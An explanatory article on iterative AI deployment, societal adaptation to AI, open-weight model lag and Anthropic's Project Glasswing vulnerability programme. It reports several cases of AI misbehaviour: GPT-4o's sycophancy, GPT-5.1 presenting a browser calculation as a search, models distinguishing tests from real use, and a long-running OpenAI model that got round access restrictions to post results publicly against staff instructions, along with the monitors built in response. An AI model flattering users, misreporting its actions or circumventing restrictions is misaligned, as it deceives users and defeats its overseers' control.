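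OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May and changed its launch rules. It can now block a launch because of deception, unreliability, personality problems or hallucination (stating false things as fact), even if the evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test results are good. OpenAI said it would add a test for sycophancy to its launch process and would in some cases invite volunteers to try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch. It also promised to announce every update to ChatGPT's models, however subtle, and to describe each update's known limitations.

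User feedback helped cause the model's flattery as well as expose it. Thumbs-up ratings pushed the model towards flattery in training, and they were also among the measures OpenAI used in the A/B test, so a model that had learned to please people in the moment was likely to do well there. A larger A/B test would probably have been misleading in the same way. After the wide release, enough people described the problem in their own words that OpenAI noticed it within two days.

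The decision to launch also bears on Brundage's complaint, made seven weeks earlier, about where OpenAI placed the burden of proof. He was thinking of far more serious dangers than flattery, but in April the testers had an impression with no measurement to support it, and OpenAI based its decision on the measurements it had. The new rules shift some of the burden of proof off the testers.

### New tests from old conversations

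OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, more than it had seen even a year before. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported a new safeguard based partly on data from real conversations. The company also added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania to its standard safety tests for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm.

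The same post estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI warned that such rare events are hard to measure. With 500 million weekly users, the figure from April, those shares would be 350,000 and 750,000 people. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI by writing model answers, grading replies or advising on the work. On a set of over 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. OpenAI had picked conversations likely to go wrong, so neither figure describes ordinary use. The standard is also somewhat imprecise, because the clinicians agreed with one another about which replies were acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time.

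Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was built on an OpenAI model, had problems in long conversations that became public in its first week. Two and a half years later, in August 2025, OpenAI still listed stronger safeguards in long conversations among the things it had to work on. By October it had a set of long test conversations based on real situations, and it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on them. Perhaps this test took so long to develop because Microsoft's cap on conversation length had made the problem less visible.

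OpenAI has since turned past use into a more general test, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Staff take a real conversation with an older model, stripped of identifying details, and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for various kinds of misbehaviour. If the company releases the new model, it repeats the measurement on real conversations to see how accurate its forecast was.

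In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For the kinds whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This comparison covers only the kinds that both methods could measure. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was only about as accurate overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, because many of the rates barely moved.

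The method would also have caught a fault that OpenAI had missed, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator but presented the result as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues' automated audit detected this behaviour when they later simulated the release. But their worst forecast was of how often the same behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4. They expected it in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations and found it in 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attributed most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can reduce.

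### A fault that employees found

In the most recent case, in 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff, but not the public, monitored access to a model it had trained to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model did things that none of the existing tests had captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. Once, after staff had told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, it got around the restrictions on outside access and published the results on a public website.

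OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that tracks the model's actions over the whole task, since actions that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can halt the model and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the first several weeks.

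OpenAI presents this as proof that iterative deployment is valuable. It is good evidence for trying a model on real work in a small, monitored setting, but it doesn't support releasing a model to the public to find such faults, since employees found this one first.

### Could better tests have found these faults?

| Fault | Could a test have found it? | Who met it first | What they had agreed to |
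|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected misuse of GPT-3 | Partly. Testers can imagine such uses but not how common they will be | OpenAI's reviewers and the people who received the spam | Recipients of spam had agreed to nothing |
| Hostile replies in long Bing chats | Yes, with long personal conversations | Users in India, then people in the preview | Preview users had joined a waiting list |
| Flattery by GPT-4o | Yes, with a test for sycophancy | ChatGPT users in general | Nothing specific, since OpenAI had not announced the update |
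| Poor replies to people in distress | Mostly, though use showed how many people were affected | The people in distress | Nothing specific to this risk |
| Unapproved actions by a long-running model | Probably, with longer tests | OpenAI staff | Trying the model under monitoring |

The missing tests in the second column are easy to name with hindsight. Before release, a developer could write any number of tests and has to guess which ones will matter, and OpenAI's guesses about GPT-3 were badly wrong. The Bing and GPT-4o cases are different because a warning already existed. A user had complained about Bing, and with GPT-4o the company's own guidelines covered the problem and its testers felt uneasy. In those two cases, the developer mainly needed to listen to the people it had already asked.

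Simulated deployment weakens the case for releasing models to discover common faults, though it needs conversations from earlier releases. Those conversations don't have to be recent or the developer's own. Williams and colleagues repeated their work with WildChat, a public collection of chats that researchers gathered in 2023 and 2024 from people who had agreed to share them. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from OpenAI's recent data. A developer that had never released anything could therefore learn a fair amount about how its chatbot would behave in public. It would learn less about a model with new abilities, because people would use it in ways that don't appear in old conversations.

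### Users as test subjects

Many people object that developers who learn this way are experimenting on their customers. The company learns from the chatbot's failures, but users are the ones it insults or encourages to act on a bad impulse. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Allyn that Microsoft's launch of the Bing chatbot was "not a responsible way to release a product" to so many people.

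Mehdi replied that "there's only so much you can find" in a laboratory, and that a company has to test with customers to find the rest. OpenAI made the same argument in 2023. The evidence for it is now better than either company had then, because models can often distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into the two groups, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will treat customers. Simulated conversations were much harder to identify as tests, and the model labelled only 5.1% of them that way.

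So a developer needs some real use, or a close imitation of it, but that doesn't settle how many people to involve or whether to ask them first. Medical researchers face a similar limit because no laboratory can show how a drug will act in every patient, so they recruit informed volunteers and start with a few. Microsoft's waiting list was a rough version of this. But Matsakis pointed out that Microsoft did not at first reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it had learned there. People who joined the preview therefore could not know about the earlier complaints. The GPT-4o update went to everyone within two days and without notice. By planning an opt-in phase, OpenAI in effect admitted that it could have asked users first, although it promised the phase only for some launches.

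The best argument for wider use is that volunteers may not resemble the people a fault would hurt most. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a trial with 1,000 typical users would on average include fewer than one of them, and a trial with enthusiasts who sign up for new software may include even fewer. OpenAI's clinicians avoided this problem by writing and grading difficult conversations, which exposed nobody to harm. But they knew to do this only after large numbers of people had brought their troubles to ChatGPT, and it is hard to imagine making that discovery in a laboratory or a small trial.

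### Visible, frequent and mostly mild

Users or staff could see nearly all of these faults on the screen. The faults were also frequent enough to appear within days or months, and mild enough for most people affected that the developer had time to respond. Release is a good way to find faults like these, but it is less suited to finding ones that are rare, hidden or irreversible.

Even a very large test can miss rare failures. OpenAI says its simulation cannot be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a one in ten chance of containing it. But if 500 million people each held one conversation a week after release, the failure would happen about fifty times a week, and the developer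 might learn of it only from the damage.

Users can't report faults that are hidden from them. GPT-4o's flattery was almost such a fault, because people in the trial liked it. Several newer safeguards depend on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Williams and colleagues caution that future models may write less readable reasoning or learn to hide their intentions.

OpenAI was able to restore the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, and later withdrew the model altogether, but a rollback doesn't help people who have already acted on bad advice. Even the trial among OpenAI's own staff had an effect that the company couldn't reverse. Its model made a public post without permission, and although OpenAI quickly closed the post, other people had already read it and were using the method in their own work.

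## How does a society adapt, and how much time does it have?

In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman was confident that people would cope with increasingly powerful AI, as long as it was released safely and incrementally. "Society is capable of adapting," he told TIME, because people are "much smarter and savvier" than many supposed experts think. The magazine judged that events had supported his view so far. Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the American and British governments announced AI initiatives and the G7 countries announced a plan to coordinate. But such plans protect people only once they are carried out, which can take years.

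### From a new model to a stolen weapon design

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that already exists, without changing who has it. The paper compares this with climate policy, where governments can cut emissions or prepare for the warming that happens anyway. It describes harm as the result of a chain of five events: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads to users (diffusion), someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has a wider impact.

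Releasing a model in stages slows its diffusion. This is not itself a form of adaptation, but it gives other people time to prepare for the last three events. Bernardi and colleagues call these preparations avoidance (measures against dangerous use), defence (against the initial harm) and remedy (against the wider impact). Their running example is spear phishing, which is phishing with messages tailored to each recipient.

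| Event | What happens in the example | What people can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a general-purpose model that can write such messages | Train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Release it in stages, or keep it on monitored servers |
| Use | The criminal automates messages to a company's staff | Avoidance: make staff names and contact details harder to find, and threaten punishment |
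| Initial harm | A message works, and the criminal gets into an arms manufacturer's confidential files | Defence: train staff, flag suspicious messages, and require colleagues' approval to open the most sensitive files |
| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die | Remedy: plant false documents among the real ones, and discourage staff with relevant know-how from working for that state |

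Punishment appears early in the table, although courts impose it last, because it works by deterring criminals beforehand. The false documents and most of the other measures in the last three rows would also work against a thief who wrote every message by hand, so the manufacturer can start on them before anyone knows which model the criminal will use.

The measures also compound. Suppose a new model lets criminals send ten times as many messages, and that avoidance, defence and remedy each halve the damage that would otherwise get through. Together they cut the damage to an eighth, so the manufacturer suffers 1.25 times as much as it did before the model appeared. If the remedy isn't ready in time, it suffers 2.5 times as much. These numbers are invented, but they show why a society can do fairly well with several mediocre protections, and why it needs most of them in place at once.

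Bernardi and colleagues do not endorse any particular measure, and some of the other remedies they describe are drastic. If AI-made propaganda misled enough voters, a government could rerun the election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done after other kinds of election failure.

### Finding out and following through

A society also has to keep adapting as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep repeating a three-step cycle. People assess a risk, choose responses, then carry them out and measure whether they work. The results inform the next assessment.

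Public release helps most with assessing a risk, though there are other ways to learn about one. Before training a model, a developer can report how much computing power it plans to use, which gives some idea of what is coming. Before release, outside experts can test the model for dangerous abilities. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, acted on a forecast when they paid for work to protect infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws became common. OpenAI's argument that people need firsthand experience is stronger for harms that nobody forecast, because usage data and incident reports are then the only evidence.

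Societies often take longer to act on a risk than to recognize it. They took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and smoking was a simpler problem, with a clearer link between cause and harm than AI usually has. Governments, companies and the public have to agree on what to do, and someone needs the money and skill to do it. Countries may also have to coordinate. In 2024 the British government's AI safety institute still lacked access to leading models before release, reportedly in part because coordinating with similar institutes in other countries was difficult.

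Some harms also get harder to reverse the longer they continue. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of AI taking many people's jobs, which could lead to economic hardship, mass discontent and political instability. By that point, a retraining programme that would have been enough at the start might fail.

### Adaptation buffers

Because adaptation is slow, some people would rather stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this can work only briefly. She accepts that AI could help terrorists cause mass deaths, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. Her objection is that although each new record-setting model costs more to train than the last, the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly once a developer has reached it.

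GPT-3 is an early example of an AI capability becoming cheaper and more widespread. Training it in 2020 took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. More recently, *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year.

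A government can monitor the few companies that train the most powerful models, but it can't monitor everyone who might obtain a given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first track large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

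Toner would instead use the time before a capability becomes widely available, which she calls an adaptation buffer. People then know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, perhaps by helping power companies rebuild their security, stockpiling protective equipment or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Toner says she is not an expert on cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these examples only as a sketch.

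She sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay wide availability, as they already do when they keep the leading models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. Researchers can also forecast a capability earlier, so that people start preparing before any model has it. Forecasting is important to gradual release because a developer that holds back a model without telling anyone what it can do gives nobody a reason to prepare.

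Toner doesn't expect buffers to be long enough in every case. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she does not "particularly like our chances". She also limits her argument to people misusing AI. Humanity has long experience of people misusing new tools, but none of machines more capable than itself. Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to losing control of AI as well, with measures such as proving a system trustworthy before it makes high-stakes decisions, requiring human approval, and removing AI decision-makers that do harm. Those measures assume that people still have the power to remove the AI, so Toner's doubts seem justified for a system able to resist them.

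### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a related argument in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, with more attention to the drawbacks of controls. AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, and its core techniques are well known. To stop a capability from spreading, a government would need lasting authority over which models companies may release, including open-weight ones. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such powers to keep growing as models improve. They also call the approach brittle, because one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it and leave a society with no other protection.

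Kapoor and Narayanan draw their evidence mainly from computer security. When worms began to spread over the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Software companies made browsers and operating systems safer, tested their code automatically, released fixes faster and paid outsiders who reported flaws. For years, automated tools have found flaws faster than people can, and anyone can download them. These tools came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, and that for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites.

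This history is encouraging about the eventual outcome but less informative about the years of adjustment before it, and AI may leave society fewer of those years. The essay also acknowledges a problem with its own proposal. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among agencies, schools, hospitals and companies, and the authors think the American federal government has become bad at this sort of work. They concede that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run and that testing before release could give defenders time, which puts them close to Toner's position.

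In June 2026, the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. According to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), the agencies believed it was no longer possible to keep AI's offensive abilities in well-meaning hands.

### Time needed and time available

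Whether gradual release gives society enough time comes down to a comparison of three periods, all counted from the day people learn what a new capability can do:

- *A* is the time they need to adapt to it.
- *N* is the time until the next step that calls for a new response.
- *L* is the time until someone offers the same capability without limits, usually by publishing open weights.

Society keeps up if the time it needs to adapt (*A*) is shorter than both the time until the next problem arrives (*N*) and the time until attackers have the capability (*L*). If *A* is longer than *N*, the next problem arrives while people are still working on the last one. If *A* is longer than *L*, attackers have the capability before the protection is ready.

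Suppose a response takes twelve months, the developer releases a new step every six months, and an open-weight version of each step appears after four. People are then exposed for eight months before the response is ready. A legislature that can handle only one such problem at a time will meet six of them in three years and deal with three. The developer could stop the backlog from growing by waiting a year between steps, which lengthens *N*. This would not lengthen *L*, which depends on how quickly others catch up. Only an earlier warning would help with the exposure, and in this example it would have to come eight months before the developer's release.

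### How often the next step comes

Release dates alone make *N* look shorter than it is. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, but Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) found that the fourth scored 61 on the testing firm's index of general ability, only one point more than the third, and cost about 17% less per task. Anyone who had adapted to the third model had little more to adapt to in the fourth, although the lower price may bring in more users. Frequent releases can also hide a delay. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) noted that Google's flagship model, due in June, had still not appeared in early September.

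Google then took a much larger step. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, that Google's score on the group's capabilities index rose from 157 in early September to 166 with Gemini 4 Argon, which the public could use from 13 October. Google gained those nine points in about six weeks, while OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts about eight points apart, some eight months apart. But Google was catching up, and Argon only tied with a model that Anthropic had already released. The time between models that set a new record is a more useful measure of how long society as a whole has to adapt. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which both set records in 2026, came out 84 days apart.

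The stages within a single release can be even shorter. Google gave Argon to partners on 30 September, 13 days before everyone else. The Chinese company Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on 23 October. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot kept that date, which left 12 days to find a reason not to publish the weights, a step that nobody can reverse.

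### How soon others catch up

The usual estimate of *L* is how far the best open-weight model trails the best model that the public can use through a developer's servers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day on which a closed model matched or beat it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, but an attacker could use Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of waiting for an American model.

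The 93-day gap slightly overstates the time people had to prepare. Kimi's weights came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model at the same level, so the buffer for that level of general ability was 64 days. The gap has grown by a day each day since then because no better open-weight model has appeared. Earlier buffers ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

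| What the estimate measures | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months on average |
| General ability, Epoch AI | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General ability, Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

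Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests leading models, measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier on cyber tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes that gap as time for defenders to prepare. AISI gave a range because the gap depended on the task. GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in June 2026, was four months behind on tests of particular skills and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks, though AISI had fewer of the long tests and trusted them less.

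Epoch AI's figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and is for a later model, GLM-5.3. The two groups used different tests, so the higher number in October doesn't show that the gap had widened again. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores behind it rest on only a few tests. A third estimate comes from Anthropic, which limited its Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) announced in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that openly available models had caught up. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 was still a little behind.

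These estimates depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so public tests may understate the lag. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. In that case the full lag is longer, but outsiders can use the extra time only if the laboratories tell them about those models.

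### How long institutions take

Laws take far longer than any of these intervals. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its first bans applied from February 2025. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal. Lawmakers then added rules for general-purpose models to the draft, and these applied from August 2025. A public release did shape the law, which fits OpenAI's argument, but the new rules took effect two years and eight months after ChatGPT came out.

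California took longer to propose a law on companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners, than to pass one. Character.AI opened its service to the public in September 2022, and more than two years passed before the legislature received Senate Bill 243 in early 2025. The bill, which among other things requires companies to remind children that they are talking to a machine, was signed by the governor that October, less than a year later, and took effect in January 2026. Faster parliamentary procedure would have saved little time compared with noticing the problem sooner.

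With *A* at one to four years and *L* at two to ten months, new legislation can't meet the condition unless someone starts it long before the capability appears. A company can meet it with smaller measures. Within weeks, the arms manufacturer in the phishing example could require a second person's approval for its most sensitive files. This favours general protections prepared in advance, such as backup power for hospitals, over rules written for one model. An existing law can also cover a new system on the day it comes out, which makes *A* close to zero.

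### Does slow uptake supply the time?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will change the economy slowly, however capable the models are. Someone has to turn a new ability into a product, regulators may have to approve it, and organisations have to change how they work. The journalist Derek Thompson, who is much more worried about AI's dangers, agrees with them about the economy so far. He points to average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. If this continues, workers and employers will have years to adjust, even with a new model released every few weeks.

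Kapoor and Narayanan themselves write that an attacker doesn't need to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. One criminal with a downloaded model can begin the same day. Some harms that involve no attacker can also occur without organisational adoption. For example, a teenager can become attached to a companion chatbot that no school or employer has adopted. The time available to adapt therefore has to be worked out separately for each kind of harm. Unemployment figures, for instance, can't be used to work out how much time there is to adapt to phishing.

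Slow uptake can also increase the risk, because most defenders work in organisations. A hospital that takes two years to approve new software will take about as long to approve protective software. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among those at risk, and want public money to help them.

Delays occur even when the defender is a skilled software company. Mozilla publishes some security fixes for its Firefox browser before it sends them to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could work out the flaw from the published fix and attack browsers that had not yet received the fix.

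## Did a head start for software defenders work in 2026?

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried to give defenders the kind of buffer that Toner describes. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding security flaws in software. It offered the model only to organisations that maintain important code, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. This programme, Project Glasswing, is the best measured test of a staged release so far, because Anthropic publishes counts of the flaws from discovery to repair and outsiders have checked them.

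Some large companies repaired their own products quickly, but open-source maintainers did not keep up. By November, the maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

### How a flaw gets repaired

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could exploit, perhaps to read private files or take over a computer. The software's maintainers fix it with a patch, a change to the code, which everyone who runs the software must then install. Many vulnerabilities also get a numbered entry in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures).

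People who find a software flaw usually report it privately to the maintainers, because a public report would also inform attackers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, describes the industry's convention. The finder publishes the details 90 days after the discovery or, if a patch comes out sooner, about 45 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it. Anthropic follows this convention, so outsiders don't learn what its models have found until months later.

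### Fifty organisations, then two hundred

Anthropic's home page for the programme, *Project Glasswing*, names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Nearly all of this support was therefore credits, with little cash to pay for repairing the flaws the model found.

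On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. Each new partner had to meet security requirements first. Nobody outside the project could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic explained in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent people from misusing such a model.

### The count on 22 May

After one month, the first partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, the top two severity grades. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. These figures come from the partners and Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check them without details that would help attackers. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had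 repaired.

The figures for open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, are more complete. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 such projects, and it gave these numbers for severe flaws:

1. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws, and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.
2. People, mostly at six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202.
3. Of those 1,752, they found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and severe.
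4. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 severe flaws to maintainers, and another 827 confirmed ones were waiting.
5. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14%.

If the unchecked flaws resembled the checked ones, the full list would contain nearly 3,900 severe flaws. The 530 include some flaws outside the 1,094 confirmed ones, because some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for a human check. For those, Anthropic relied on the model's estimate of severity.

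Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most of the 90-day windows were still open, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. The first reason is now much weaker, but the third still applies. Even in May, there was a backlog before flaws reached maintainers, since nobody had yet checked 72% of those the model rated as severe.

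### Repairing your own code and other people's

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that more than 100 developers worked on the effort for about two months, and that Mozilla had started it in February, before Glasswing was public. Other companies also did well with weaker models. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, its users patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could use.

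A company that scans its own code can go straight from finding a flaw to fixing it, because its staff know the code, can ask each other whether the flaw matters, and are paid to fix it. An open-source maintainer gets a report from a stranger and has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, write and test a patch, and agree with the finder on when to publish, often unpaid and in spare time. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic wrote that severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but most of the severe flaws it had reported had no patch yet, so this average presumably covers only the quicker repairs.

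*Myths in R2Land* was written by pancake, who maintains radare2, a tool for analysing programs, mostly alone and as a hobby. The tool has over a million lines of code. In October he signed up for a new Anthropic service that scans open-source projects, and two weeks later he received 372 reports by email. He tested them all, found no false alarms and was impressed, but his project's policy is to fix and publish any known flaw within 24 hours.

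Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a worse experience. He received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 34 that were public by early November. The curl project had decided that 19 of these were not vulnerabilities and that six were of low severity, and it had yet to judge the other nine. Wrong or exaggerated reports take time to refute. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, not privately, because so many reports were arriving from all sources.

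AI can write patches as well as find flaws, but its patches can be wrong or incomplete. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws under varying conditions. Few patches closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. The models often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or satisfied the tests without removing the cause. The researchers chose hard cases, so AI may do better on routine ones. Still, a skilled person has to check each patch, and the volunteer projects lack skilled people.

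### What the November figures measure

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has followed Glasswing critically since April. Its latest review, reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), uses Anthropic's public ledger of 2 November. The ledger had 7,349 entries, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Of the remaining 5,276, Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, reported 4,866 more to maintainers, and not yet reported the other 193.

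These numbers are consistent, but the percentages in the article use different denominators. Poireault describes the 4,866 as almost 13% of the 5,276, but they are 92% of the 5,276 and 13% of 37,966, the number of possible flaws that Claude models had found by then. The article also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966, which gives a repair rate of about 0.6%. This rate measures maintainers' performance poorly because they can't repair flaws that nobody has told them about. Of the flaws in the ledger that Anthropic had reported, 4.3% were marked as fixed.

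Even 4.3% is probably too low. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws on the dashboard that accompanies the ledger. KIberblick explains that this figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report, and that only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Neither number can be compared with the 75 patches from May, which were for severe flaws only. A message archived by Openwall (2026), a software security project, contains the dashboard's 22 May figures for all levels of severity, which allow a fair comparison.

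| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week, while Anthropic reported about 149. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because some of the reports are wrong and maintainers will decide that some real flaws aren't worth fixing. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check.

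VulnCheck's harshest claim is that repair has almost stopped, because the ledger gained only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November. That count leaves out most of the patches Anthropic knows of, so it is weak evidence of a halt. VulnCheck also treats the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while reports sit unanswered. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so duplicates show that Anthropic was counting some flaws twice and don't indicate how many other people had found them.

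The critics have a stronger case about who does the work. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws, and Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes Anthropic's response, OSS Scanner, which is the service pancake signed up for. Projects that join get the model's reports immediately, without human review, so Anthropic can send more reports, but the maintainers have to check them.

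KIberblick runs a much smaller search, and it checks each finding and attaches a reproducible proof before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% of those flaws now have a fix. KIberblick is promoting its own service, and its sample is small, but the result suggests that maintainers fix most of the flaws reported to them when the reports are few and well prepared.

### Are attackers using the flaws?

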